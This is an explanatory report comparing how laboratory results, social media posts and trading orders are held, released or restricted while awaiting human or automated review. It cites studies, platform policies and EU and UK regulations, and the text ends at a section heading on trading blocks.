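The non-profit Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) published the guideline *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (AUTO15) in 2019. The guideline covers how to design and validate rules for chemistry, haematology, coagulation and several other fields, and when a person should intervene. It recommends rules that a laboratory can extend from simple criteria to more complex ones. It doesn't prescribe rules for particular tests, and it excludes fields such as microbiology and transfusion medicine. CLSI reaffirmed the text without changes in June 2025.

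William Marquardt, who chaired the work on AUTO15, argued in CLSI's announcement that laboratories should care about autoverifying more than 90% of results. Review can take up most of a laboratory's time and skilled labour, vacancies are rising, and doctors keep ordering more tests and more kinds of test. He said most laboratories either did not use autoverification or autoverified less than 60% of results.

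A high rate does not by itself show that the rules are good, since a laboratory can reach any rate by loosening them. Starks and colleagues did more than most to rule this out. Over six months, their laboratory received 132,432 specimens for blood counts, and technologists reviewed 7.8% of them. The researchers then looked for rules that sent many samples to review without helping patients.

One of the analyser's rules flagged any sample in which immature granulocytes, a kind of young white cell, made up at least 2% of white cells. In one month, this rule flagged 9.6% of samples and was the only reason for reviewing 804 of them. In 570 of those 804, the share was below 5%, the manufacturer's default threshold. Some of the 570 contained more worrying cells, but earlier tests had already found such cells in all of those patients. The laboratory therefore raised the threshold to 5%.

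It also switched to a better method of counting platelets (described below). Together, the changes raised the autoverification rate for full blood count panels from 87.8% to 93.5%. This avoided about 14,500 manual reviews a year, or roughly 2,400 hours of work at ten minutes each.

The evidence for the new threshold is good but not conclusive. Even if 570 reviews find nothing new, the true rate of new findings could still be as high as about one in 200. At that rate, the laboratory would miss about 35 a year among the 6,840 samples it no longer reviews for this reason. It may be right to accept this, because the reviews also delayed results. A differential that needed manual review took about 90 minutes on average to reach the doctor, mostly because it had to wait for someone to start the review, which usually took between five and fifteen minutes.

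Starks and colleagues estimated the work saved, but did not time results before and after the change. Çinpolat did. She compared one month before autoverification with an equivalent month afterwards, when the laboratory had about the same workload, staff and analysers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency tests: median time | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Emergency tests: over the 75-minute target | 16.9% | 14.2% |
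| Routine tests: median time | 80 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Routine tests: over the 240-minute target | 3.2% | 2.9% |

These gains are useful but modest, and something else may have contributed to them, since there was no comparison group. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a larger improvement. The median time fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes, and 77.8% of results passed.

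In Çanakkale, 71.1% of results passed. Most of the others fell outside the permitted range, and failed delta checks were the second most common cause of holds. For chemistry tests, the third was interference from haemolysis or similar problems. Some of these holds probably achieved little, because the rules hold an abnormal result even if it has barely changed. A patient in intensive care, for example, may have an abnormal C-reactive protein every day. Çinpolat suggests letting stable abnormal results through.

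Only 21% of tubes passed completely, compared with 71.1% of individual results, because one tube supplies many tests and any of them can fail. If a tube had five tests, and each independently had a 71.1% chance of passing, all five would pass only 18% of the time. So even when most results pass, a doctor can usually be left waiting for a person to review the rest before the report is complete. Partial release matters most for long panels.

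Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software released a result that a specialist would have stopped, because the hospital did not compare the two decisions for every sample. Even a full comparison would have had limits, because a specialist's opinion is an imperfect standard. In another Turkish study that she cites, agreement between seven human reviewers and a laboratory's rules ranged from minimal to moderate.

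### Repeats, added tests and telephone calls

A laboratory can often get more evidence from the sample without waiting for a person. In *reflex testing*, one result automatically triggers another test. The laboratory in Iowa used to count platelets by an electrical method, which does not always distinguish them from fragments of red cells. If the count was low, the analyser repeated it with a fluorescent dye that identifies platelets more reliably. This happened in 8% of samples and delayed the whole blood count until the second result was ready. The laboratory eventually used the dye for every sample, which made most of these repeats unnecessary, although the dye reagents had cost about 50% more at the start of the project.

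Repeating the same test on the same sample is of limited use. Clinical Laboratory News cites a College of American Pathologists study in which 61% of laboratories always repeated critical results. At the slow end, this delayed reports by 17 to 21 minutes. The practice dates from a time when instruments were less consistent. In *To Repeat or Not to Repeat*, a study of critical chemistry values, repeat testing took about 355 hours of analysis and gave results very similar to the originals. The study recommends against routine repeats, though they may be worthwhile when a result falls outside the range the analyser can measure reliably.

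Measuring the same sample again can reveal an analyser error, but it can't fix a problem with the sample. If cells burst when a nurse drew the blood, or if the tube is labelled with the wrong patient's name, the second measurement will be wrong in the same way. The laboratory then needs new blood, which takes much longer. In Wilson and colleagues' study of potassium in haemolysed samples, the median time between the two blood draws was 145 minutes. Sometimes another draw isn't reasonable. *The importance of hemolysis detection among neonates for interpretation of potassium results* describes a newborn whose care team did not repeat a doubtful test for fear of taking too much blood.

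A laboratory can also report in stages. A *preliminary report* gives doctors the results available now, and a *final report* replaces it when the work is complete. Iowa in effect does this when it releases a blood count and holds the differential. The Cork hospital that treated the patient with persistent haemolysis, described earlier, also shared partial results informally before it had a graded rule. The biochemistry consultant telephoned her doctors to tell them what range a blocked result was probably in and whether it was rising or falling, and staff recorded the advice (Rico Ríos and colleagues). After the hospital adopted the rule, the share of her results released as cautious "guide values" rose from 3% to 25%.

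If a released result turns out to be wrong, the laboratory issues a *corrected report*. US federal rules require it to promptly notify the person who ordered the test and to keep both the original report and the correction. The original matters because a doctor may already have acted on it, and anyone who later reviews the treatment needs to know what the doctor saw.

Laboratories use telephone calls for results that can't wait for a doctor to look at the record. US rules require laboratories to report critical values immediately (Paxton, 2008, *Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit*). *Notification of critical results* examined 3,545 notifications from 121 laboratories and found that the typical laboratory took a median of five minutes to reach someone after completing the test. In the Croatian survey, only 53% of laboratories reported critical results within 30 minutes of confirming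 them. A call lets the doctor ask questions and supply information that the laboratory doesn't have, but it takes staff time, so laboratories can't call about every doubtful result.

### The haemolysed potassium

Potassium from a haemolysed sample is the standard hard case. Red cells contain about 150 millimoles of potassium per litre, compared with 3.5 to 5.5 in serum. If 1% of the cells burst, the result therefore rises by about 1.5 millimoles per litre, according to *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples*.

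Lippi, Cadamuro and colleagues (2018), in *Practical recommendations for managing hemolyzed samples in clinical chemistry testing*, give guidance on behalf of a working group of the European federation for laboratory medicine. They tell laboratories to set two thresholds for each test. Above the lower one, haemolysis distorts the result by more than measurement standards allow. Above the higher one, the distortion exceeds the reference change value, the same quantity that Çanakkale uses for delta checks. The laboratory then does one of four things:

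- Below the lower threshold, it releases the result normally.
- Between the two thresholds, it releases the result with a comment that haemolysis may have raised or lowered it and that the doctor should consider a new sample.
- Above the higher threshold, it replaces the result with a comment suggesting a new sample.
- If the sample contains more than 10 grams of free haemoglobin per litre, it withholds all the chemistry results.

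Suppose a patient's true potassium is 4.0, the lower threshold is a 5% distortion, and the higher one is Çanakkale's 14.4%. If haemolysis adds 0.1, the laboratory releases the result without comment. If it adds 0.4, the laboratory releases the result with a comment, and if it adds 0.6, the laboratory withholds the result. By the rough figure above, four burst cells in a thousand are enough to add 0.6.

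Lippi and colleagues support releasing results in the middle range because the error is too small to cause inappropriate treatment, whereas withholding a result could delay treatment for a dangerous potassium level. They reject formulas that subtract the estimated effect of haemolysis, since that effect varies too much between people. Where doctors often overlook comments, they suggest printing "see comment" in place of the number and putting the number in the comment.

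Above the higher threshold, the guidance favours withholding the result, which can put patients at risk. *Rejection of hemolyzed samples can jeopardize patient safety* (Barbato, Campelo and colleagues, 2020) describes a ten-year-old boy with a severe asthma attack in a Brazilian emergency room. Doctors gave him intravenous salbutamol, which opens the airways but also lowers potassium. His sample contained 2.3 grams of free haemoglobin per litre, well above the laboratory's limit of 0.9, so a technician withheld his potassium result of 3.9. The doctor saw signs of low potassium and phoned to ask for the result, but the technician refused because the sample was haemolysed.

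A second test on different equipment might have helped, but the laboratory withheld that result too because the blood contained tiny clots. A new sample showed a potassium of 2.1, which is dangerously low. The correct result took an hour and 45 minutes, while the benchmark that Barbato and colleagues cite is an average of less than 36 minutes. They argue that reporting the 3.9 could have let the doctor start treatment at once.

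They are probably right about this patient, although under the European guidance the laboratory would also have withheld the number. The potassium may have fallen further between the samples, but the gap of 1.8 is far more than the guidance permits. The guidance is based on the size of the error and gives little weight to its direction. Cells that burst in the tube can only add potassium, so a haemolysed 3.9 means the true value is 3.9 or lower, which is what a doctor who suspects low potassium needs to know. A haemolysed 5.9, like the one in Devera's case, is much less informative.

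The laboratory's best option was probably to tell the doctor by phone that the sample read 3.9 and that the real value was likely lower. The doctor had already called, so this would have taken no extra time. If the laboratory had released 3.9 as an ordinary result, another doctor might have stopped worrying, because it lies within the normal range.

For high readings, the right choice depends more on the patient. Wilson and colleagues studied 66 emergency patients whose haemolysed samples showed high potassium. Their median reading fell from 5.8 to 3.9 on repeat, and none of them truly had high potassium. With so few patients, the true rate of high potassium in this group could be as high as 6%. The study also excluded people who were over 64, had poor kidney function or took certain medicines that affect potassium. The man in Lehman's case, whose heart stopped after his doctors discounted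 a haemolysed reading, was 72 and had kidney disease. Withholding a high reading could kill a patient like him, though it may do little harm to a healthy 40-year-old.

Laboratories can't distinguish these patients with rules based only on the sample. In Çanakkale, concerns about data security kept clinical information out of the middleware, so the laboratory could not write rules that took a patient's diagnosis into account. Laboratories also use very different thresholds for haemolysis. In a survey of 1,160 European laboratories that Barbato and colleagues cite, some treated a sample as haemolysed at 0.1 grams of free haemoglobin per litre and others only at 1 gram. One hospital could therefore report a result where another would ask for more blood.

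Better thresholds can reduce the problem. Haemolysis also raises AST, an enzyme used to detect liver damage, but the added amount matters less when the true level is already high. The Mayo Clinic therefore began to accept more haemolysis in samples with higher AST results. The share of AST tests that needed a new sample fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which avoided 708 repeat collections in about a year. Troponin rises after a heart attack, but haemolysis makes it look too low. The laboratory kept strict haemolysis limits for troponin results near the values that guide diagnosis.

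### Can machine learning choose better?

Fixed rules use one or two numbers at a time, while a machine-learning model can combine dozens. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, tested such models using 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand. They classified 30.9% of the counts as needing review, usually because the analyser's differential disagreed too much with one done by hand. They trained the models on 80% of the data and compared them with the hospital's existing rules on the rest. The best model used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

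The paper reports percentages, which correspond to approximately these numbers among the 12,641 test samples:

| | Held | Held unnecessarily | Released but needed review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital's rules | 8,230 | 4,760 | 430 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 95% | 5,330 | 1,620 | 190 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 97.5% | 6,520 | 2,710 | 100 |

At the 95% setting, the model held about a third fewer samples than the rules and let through fewer than half as many that needed review. Moving to 97.5% would catch about 100 more samples that needed review but would also cause about 1,100 more unnecessary reviews. The laboratory can choose between these settings based on how many reviewers it has and how serious the extra misses at 95% would be.

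However, the hospital's rules were easy to beat because they held more than half of the good results. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol cite an earlier rule-based system that held only about 22% of good results and missed none that needed review. The two are not directly comparable because their data differed, but a hospital with poor rules may gain a lot just by improving them, as Iowa did.

Some errors also matter much more than others. Of the 19,540 samples that needed review, 18,703 had a disagreement in the differential, and only 358 contained blasts. A model could catch 95% of all the problem samples and still do badly on those with blasts, so a laboratory would need to measure performance on blasts separately before relying on the model. The study was retrospective and covered one hospital, and the model didn't use delta checks. The model would also need monitoring after installation,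 because its accuracy could decline as patients or equipment change.

### Who pays for the hold?

Laboratories can hold doubtful results by default because they have advantages that many other organisations lack. The number of patients limits the number of samples. Staff can often test the same blood again; the Mayo Clinic, for example, stores chemistry samples for seven days. Most results also pass. In Iowa, four in five samples had no flag, so technologists could concentrate on the rest.

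These conditions don't hold equally everywhere. A public laboratory in Pretoria rejected 29,806 potassium results in 2018, or 15.1% of the total (McAlpine and Chale-Matsau, 2023, *Impact of potassium test sample rejections on routine laboratory service, South Africa*). When the sample is at fault, a rejection may mean another blood draw and another wait.

When the same rules apply to every sample, the delays also fall mostly on the sickest patients, who need their results soonest. Illness produces the abnormal values and sudden changes that the rules flag. In Iowa, 52.5% of samples from children's and newborns' intensive care units had at least one flag, compared with about 10% or fewer from most outpatient clinics. In Çanakkale, 65% of emergency results passed automatically, compared with 73.3% of routine ones.

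Night shifts may make this worse. Starks and colleagues note that the 90-minute average for a manual differential depends on staffing and workload. Fewer samples arrive at night, but fewer people are there to review them, so the average wait could be longer or shorter. The greater risk is to results that need someone who is not in the building. A technologist can examine a slide overnight, but if a pathologist also has to see it, the patient may have to wait until the day shift unless one is on call.

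## What happens to a social media post while it waits for a moderator?

A social media post is usually public by the time somebody flags it, so the platform has to leave it up, take it down or show it to fewer people until a moderator reviews it. Meta and YouTube have used these options on a very large scale, and each option has caused problems that the companies later had to explain.

### From upload to appeal

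Software makes the first check before a post appears. In *hash matching*, it calculates a short code, or hash, from each uploaded image or video and compares it with a database of hashes of known illegal material. Platforms often use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A platform can remove a match "without anyone having to see it first", according to *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The post doesn't need to wait for a moderator because the same material is already in the database.

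Hash matching can't recognise anything new, but platforms immediately publish the posts it doesn't match because they could not hire enough moderators to review them first. By the Facebook figures that Lykouris and Weng cite, holding just 1% of posts for review would have required each reviewer to clear about 1,900 every working day, or one every 15 seconds.

Classifiers and user reports flag suspicious posts. According to Meta's account of the process, updated in November 2024, it is usually simple to tell whether a post breaks the rules. People handle the harder cases, such as posts with an unclear tone, complicated language or images that depend on context. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software sends each case to reviewers who know the language and the subject. If the reviewer removes the post, the poster can usually appeal, which starts a second wait.

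Livestreams fit this sequence badly because the harm may be over before the case reaches the front of any queue. Ofcom, the British regulator, proposed in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) that services with livestreaming should be able to recognise reports of imminent physical harm. It also proposed that they have human moderators available at all times to act while the stream is running, which would mean paying for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

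### How Meta ranks its queue

Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of those posts were harmless or mildly offensive, so reviewers had less time for the worst material. Meta now ranks cases from all sources by how much online or offline harm the post could do, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules.

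Meta's description doesn't give the weight of each factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the software multiplies a severity score by the number of further views it expects and by the probability of a violation. An insult with a severity of 1, an 80% chance of breaking the rules and 50 expected views would score 40. A video that may incite violence, with a severity of 10, a 20% chance of breaking the rules and 100,000 expected views, would score 200,000. Reviewers would see the video first, even though the insult is more likely to break the rules.

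This is a sensible use of a reviewer's next few minutes, but it changes who waits. When reviewers take cases in order of arrival, everyone waits in a busy period. When they take the most urgent first, the top cases move quickly, while newer and more urgent cases can keep overtaking one at the bottom. If more work arrives than reviewers can do, they may never get to it. (A later section covers better and worse ways to set such priorities.)

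The ranking also depends on predictions from the same software whose mistakes reviewers are supposed to catch. If a classifier labels a threat written in slang as a joke, the threat gets a low rank and may never reach a person who would understand it. Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so the classifier can't learn from a mistake that nobody reviews. A platform could find some of these mistakes by sending reviewers a small random sample of low-ranked posts.

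### Reports that nobody reads

In March 2020, when the pandemic left Facebook short of moderators, the company warned that some reports would get no human review. In June 2023, Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* found that Facebook was still closing some reports without human review if its software rated them lower risk. The company told the people who filed them that because of the high volume of reports "we weren't able to review your report this time". Meta would not tell Axios how many reports ended this way.

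After the reporter posted publicly about the difficulties transgender people were facing, several anti-transgender memes and comments appeared beneath the post. The reporter flagged those that seemed to break Facebook's rules, and Facebook removed none of them. It said some were acceptable and it had not reviewed others. When the reporter contacted Facebook's press office, the company took down all but three, including at least one it had said it was not reviewing.

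This was a handful of comments, and a complaint from a journalist probably gets more careful attention than an ordinary report. Still, at least one comment that Facebook had declined to review broke its rules. Some comments it had already judged acceptable did too, so sending every report through the usual process would not have solved the problem. Meta replied that rule-breaking content was extremely rare across its platforms. That can be true even if a few people receive a lot of it, because the average includes billions of views by people who are not being harassed.

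By November 2024, Meta was instead saying that people would not necessarily review a reported post, and that where its software could analyse the post, the software would take action "or not". A report can therefore end with the software taking no action. If the software is accurate, this is better than no assessment, but the person who reported the post may find it hard to tell the difference.

Two months later, in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that automated scanning would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Meta would act on less serious violations only after someone reported the post. This made reports more important, but less serious cases also rank lowest in the queue. Kaplan added that Meta had begun using large language models to provide a second opinion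 on some posts before enforcing its rules. This form of rerouting may settle some cases that would otherwise wait for a person.

### Leaving the post up: Meta's cross-check programme

A post usually stays up until someone reviews it. Under its cross-check programme, Meta left up even posts that its first assessment had found to break the rules. The Oversight Board examined the programme in its *Policy Advisory Opinion on Meta's Cross-Check Program* (2022), after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed details from internal documents.

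Cross-check was meant to prevent wrongful removals. Meta told the Board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. The Board pointed out that Meta would make a million mistakes a day even if 99% of those decisions were right. Wrongly removing a post by a head of state or a news organisation can deprive millions of people of something important and embarrass Meta. The company therefore kept a list of politicians, celebrities, business partners and others whose posts got extra review before Meta removed anything. In 2021 it added a second route, in which an algorithm could select any user's posts for extra review.

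Meta took more than five days on average to complete the extra review of a post from someone on the list. The average was 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Posts get most of their views in the first few days, so the decision often came too late to prevent much harm. Quick decisions were especially important in Afghanistan and Syria, where a post could contribute to violence.

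In 2019 the footballer Neymar, who had more than 100 million followers, posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Meta would normally have removed them quickly, but a backlog in cross-check left the post up for more than a day. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the post received 56 million views. Neymar was on the cross-check list because of his large audience, which also made the delay much more harmful. The Board found it hard to understand why such a post had not gone to the front of the queue.

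The Board recommended that Meta remove or hide highly severe content that had failed the first assessment while additional review continued. Meta should replace a hidden post with a notice saying the post was under review. For less serious material, Meta could reduce the post's reach instead. The choice would depend on the possible harm and the rule the post seemed to break, not on whether a celebrity or business partner had posted it.

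The Board also told Meta to hire enough reviewers to run the programme without a backlog, and not to shorten the queue by having its algorithm select fewer posts. The second instruction matters because an organisation can always improve its waiting times by admitting fewer cases. Meta said in March 2023 that it would carry out most of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part.

The Board's approach is better than leaving everything up, but it depends on how accurate the first assessment is. If that assessment is often wrong, hiding severe content will sometimes silence a journalist who posted footage of an atrocity, which is the mistake extra review is meant to prevent. A platform that hides such posts therefore needs to review them within hours, while people still want to see them.

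### Taking the post down first: YouTube in 2020

YouTube made the opposite choice when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home. Normally its software flagged videos and people decided whether to remove them. In March 2020, YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review. It later explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose to remove too much. In areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it accepted less accurate decisions to catch more harmful videos.

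Removals nearly doubled in the first full quarter of the policy, according to YouTube's transparency report:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Half of the appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals. Creators appealed against fewer than 3% of them, and people who think their video was acceptable are more likely to appeal than people who know it wasn't. On appeal, YouTube decided that at least 161,000 of its 11.4 million removals, or 1.4%, were mistakes. It seems very likely that some creators with acceptable videos didn't appeal, so the true number is probably higher.

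YouTube removed 5.3 million more videos in the second quarter than in the first, and reinstated 120,000 more. If the change in policy caused both increases, YouTube reversed about one in 44 of the extra removals. That might be a reasonable trade-off if most of the rest were recruitment videos for terrorist groups, but a poor one if most were harmless clips whose creators never appealed. The totals don't show which is true, because they don't show what was in the unappealed videos.

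YouTube reduced the harm from its mistakes in three ways. It assigned extra staff to appeals so that wrongly removed videos could return sooner. It generally gave no *strike* for a video that software had removed without human review, unless YouTube was highly confident that the video broke the rules. (Strikes are formal penalties that can eventually close a channel.) It also warned that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search, on the homepage or in recommendations, which meant it could limit a video's reach without removing it.

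The decision about strikes is especially worth copying. A platform may have good reason to hide a post before anyone has judged it, but it has much less reason to punish the person who posted it. The platform can easily restore a video, but someone who loses their account may also lose their audience and income.

Facebook had the same shortage of reviewers but different results. Its enforcement report for April to June 2020 shows that it acted on about 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million the previous quarter. Facebook said this was because fewer people were available to review them. Appeals also dropped sharply because Facebook could not always offer them, so the drop does not show that its decisions had improved.

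YouTube's approach became less attractive once its reviewers could return. In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was giving more decisions back to people. Mistaken removals have remained common elsewhere. Kaplan wrote in January 2025 that Meta was removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in ten of these removals might have been mistakes. He was arguing for less moderation and did not explain how Meta had calculated the estimate, so it is only a rough guide.

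### Reducing the post's reach: the *New York Post* story

Facebook scores the posts that each user might see and puts those with the highest scores near the top of the feed. To demote a post, Facebook lowers its score. The post stays online and people can still share it, but it appears further down, so fewer users see it.

On 14 October 2020, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father, Joe Biden, was then running for president. The same day, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said on Twitter that outside fact-checkers could examine the story, and that Facebook was reducing its distribution in the meantime. He described this as the company's standard process for slowing the spread of misinformation. Twitter stopped users from posting links to the story, but reversed this within days.

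Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recalled in a 2022 podcast interview that the demotion lasted five or seven days. The election was on 3 November, 20 days after publication, so a seven-day demotion would have covered about a third of the time in which the story could influence voters.

Zuckerberg gave a fuller account in an August 2024 letter to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. The FBI had warned Facebook before the election about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. When the story appeared, Facebook sent it to fact-checkers and demoted it while waiting for their answer. Zuckerberg wrote that the reporting turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story". He added that Meta no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

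A general warning like the FBI's can make a company too quick to suspect a particular story. The FBI's warning was a reason to check where the emails came from, but not evidence that they were part of a Russian operation. Neither Facebook nor its fact-checkers could have settled that question quickly. When an answer is likely to take weeks, demoting a post "pending review" mostly reduces its audience.

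The practice continued elsewhere, as with the Philippine protest video. In January 2025, Kaplan announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. He also said that Meta was demoting too many posts merely because its software predicted a violation, and that the company would end most of these demotions and require more confidence for the rest.

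Under *Types of Content We Demote*, which Meta updated in July 2025, the company still demotes posts that it considers problematic or low in quality. How much it demotes a post can depend on the software's confidence level and how often the poster has broken the rules. Meta may also change its practice temporarily in one region or during a critical event. Many of these demotions apply to posts that Meta allows but doesn't want to promote, such as sexually suggestive photos, so they aren't interim measures that a reviewer has to confirm or lift.

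### Is reduced reach a good compromise?

Reduced reach has advantages over both leaving a post up and taking it down. It limits how many people see a harmful post before a moderator does. If the post turns out to be fine, the platform can restore its ranking, and its comments and links will still be there. People who already know about the post can usually still find and discuss it.

It can also suit weak evidence. A classifier that is only 30% confident gives a platform little justification for removing a post, but perhaps enough for recommending it less often. The platform can then strengthen or lift the restriction as more evidence arrives. (The section on how long a hold may last works through the arithmetic of partial release.)

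However, posters often can't tell that their post has been demoted. A removal is noticeable, but someone whose post gets 400 views instead of 1,000 may think it was dull or badly timed. If the platform doesn't tell them, they can't appeal, and the platform doesn't learn of its mistakes. YouTube learned that it had wrongly removed 161,000 videos because their creators noticed and complained. The *New York Post* learned of its demotion only because Facebook announced it publicly, which platforms don't do for ordinary users.

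Reduced reach is also hard to undo. Lifting a demotion restores a post's ranking but not the views it lost, and after a week there may be little interest left. This matters more for election news or a call to join a protest tomorrow than for a recipe video that people will still search for next year. Posts about current events also spread fast, so a system that looks for viral content is more likely to pick them out and demote them.

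The same timing is the best argument for acting quickly against posts that really are harmful. A false claim that a polling station has closed does most of its damage before the polls close, so restricting it the next day is too late. Milder treatments such as demotion still have this timing problem, but platforms can reduce it by reviewing demoted posts before other cases of similar severity, telling posters at once, and ending the demotion after a fixed time if no reviewer has reached the post.

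For most suspicious posts, reduced reach with these protections seems better than removal. Reduced reach is not enough for credible threats or intimate images posted without consent, since showing them to even a small audience can do serious harm. Limiting the reach of political news requires stronger evidence than a classifier's guess, because a late correction may be almost useless.

### European rules on hidden restrictions

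Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act addresses demotions that posters can't see. When a platform restricts a post, including by removing or demoting it, because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it must generally give the poster a clear and specific *statement of reasons* by the date the restriction begins. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision.

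The article makes no exception for temporary restrictions. The statement must include, where relevant, how long the restriction will last, so a platform can't easily argue that a demotion is exempt because it will end soon. A platform might instead argue that a demotion during a check rests only on a suspicion that the post broke a rule, not on a finding. This argument seems weak, because accepting it would let a platform avoid the duty by postponing its decision.

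Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain through the platform's own free system, although the smallest companies are exempt. The platform must not decide these complaints by automated means alone. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under Article 21, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

A Dutch case shows why an explanation matters. In 2023, X limited the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher who had shared an article critical of a proposed EU law on detecting child sexual abuse material. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached the Digital Services Act by not properly explaining the restriction. The restriction appears to have been a false positive, which was particularly unfortunate because Mekić was taking part in a debate about automated detection.

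People who report posts also have rights. When someone submits a proper notice of illegal content, Article 16 requires the platform to decide on it in a timely, diligent and objective way, and to tell the person the result. The platform must also disclose any use of automated tools in the decision. A reply that the company was too busy to look would be hard to reconcile with this duty. The article concerns illegal content, so it gives less protection to someone who reports a legal post that breaks the platform's own rules.

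The law does much more to limit secrecy than delay. None of these articles sets a fixed deadline for the review, so a platform can notify a poster immediately, offer an appeal and still take a week to consider it.

### Britain's new rule for children's feeds

British policy has moved towards requiring platforms to restrict suspicious posts before anyone has judged them. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that services should not recommend material that might be illegal "unless and until it has been reviewed". People could still have found such a post on the poster's own page, for instance, but the platform's recommendation system would not have shown it to anyone. Ofcom's reasons included the rapid spread of illegal content online during the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024.

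In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2025) raises concerns about the wider set of proposals. He points out that legal duties to detect, block or remove content affect users' freedom of expression, so they must be clear and certain enough to comply with European human rights law. He also contrasts the British approach with the Digital Services Act, which prohibits governments from requiring platforms to monitor content generally.

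As Smith reads the feed proposal, a suspicious post would have stayed out of recommendations until moderators found it to be legal. A backlog would therefore have prolonged the restriction on the poster, and if no moderator ever looked at the post, the restriction would never have ended.

The final version, published by Ofcom on 16 November 2026, is narrower. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services act to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. In practice, a service will have to act before it knows whether the content is illegal. Britain's online safety minister told Parliament that the measure is meant to protect children from suspected illegal content "while it is assessed" (Murray, 2026, in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The measure covers suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content, according to Martin (2026),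 in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

The interim treatment is much the same as in the 2025 proposal, but it applies to fewer users. Under the proposal, a wrongly flagged post about a terrorist attack would have dropped out of everyone's recommendations. Under the final version, a service can keep recommending it to adults. A false positive therefore does much less harm to the poster and to public debate, but adults may continue to see posts that later turn out to be illegal.

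The change also fits Ofcom's limited trust in detection software. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically and will consult on other harms in spring 2027. Software could still be accurate enough to filter what a platform recommends to a 13-year-old, even if it isn't accurate enough to control what everyone may see.

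The new feed rule may protect fewer children than it appears to, because the government also plans to ban under-16s from social media. On services that the ban covers, the rule would mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds and any younger children who get round the ban. Ofcom has already set aside some proposed limits on children's livestreams because of the planned ban.

The rule isn't in force yet. Parliament has 40 days to object, and if it doesn't, Ofcom can issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later. Martin expects this to happen in February 2027. Services can then follow the codes to meet their legal duties, though the Online Safety Act also lets them use other measures that achieve the same protection.

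Neither Ofcom's announcement nor the minister's statement mentions a deadline for assessing a suspicious post. A service with a long backlog could therefore keep a harmless post out of children's feeds for weeks, and the poster might not notice because adults would still see it. This is a small loss for most posts, but it is more serious when a classifier wrongly flags a charity's advice to suicidal teenagers as encouraging suicide, because the teenagers who most need that advice may no longer receive it.

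## How do trading systems stop a suspect order when nobody can check it in time?

Trading firms and exchanges let software refuse or suspend suspect orders, often without any later review. Social media platforms can restrict a suspicious post for days while it waits for a moderator, but share trading rarely allows even a few minutes, because an algorithm can sell hundreds of millions of dollars of shares in that time. If the software refuses an order, the trader can usually correct it and resend it.

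A large order goes through several controls. The firm's software first compares it with preset limits. An execution algorithm then splits it into small pieces, sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours, and suspends the order if something looks wrong. The exchange limits how far the price can move in a short time and may pause trading. If these controls fail, the firm can use a *kill switch*, which cancels all its orders that have not yet traded, and the exchange may cancel some completed trades.

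### Hard and soft blocks

A *soft block* is a warning that the trader can override, while a *hard block* stops the order and the trader cannot override it. If a firm sets a soft block at $50 million and a hard block at $250 million, an order for $40 million goes through, one for $80 million brings up a warning, and the software refuses one for $400 million.

EU rules require hard blocks in algorithmic trading, where a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing or size. The blocks must cover an order's price, its value and the number of shares. They must also limit how many messages a firm sends to an exchange and how often an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says a block isn't hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. It also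 says traders shouldn't be able to get round a block by splitting a refused order into smaller ones.

Soft blocks, which traders can override, are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. They suit orders that are unusual but may well be genuine. ESMA advises firms to require a deliberate step to override one, such as retyping the order details. If a trader triggers several, the staff who monitor trading should get an alert.

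### How Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake

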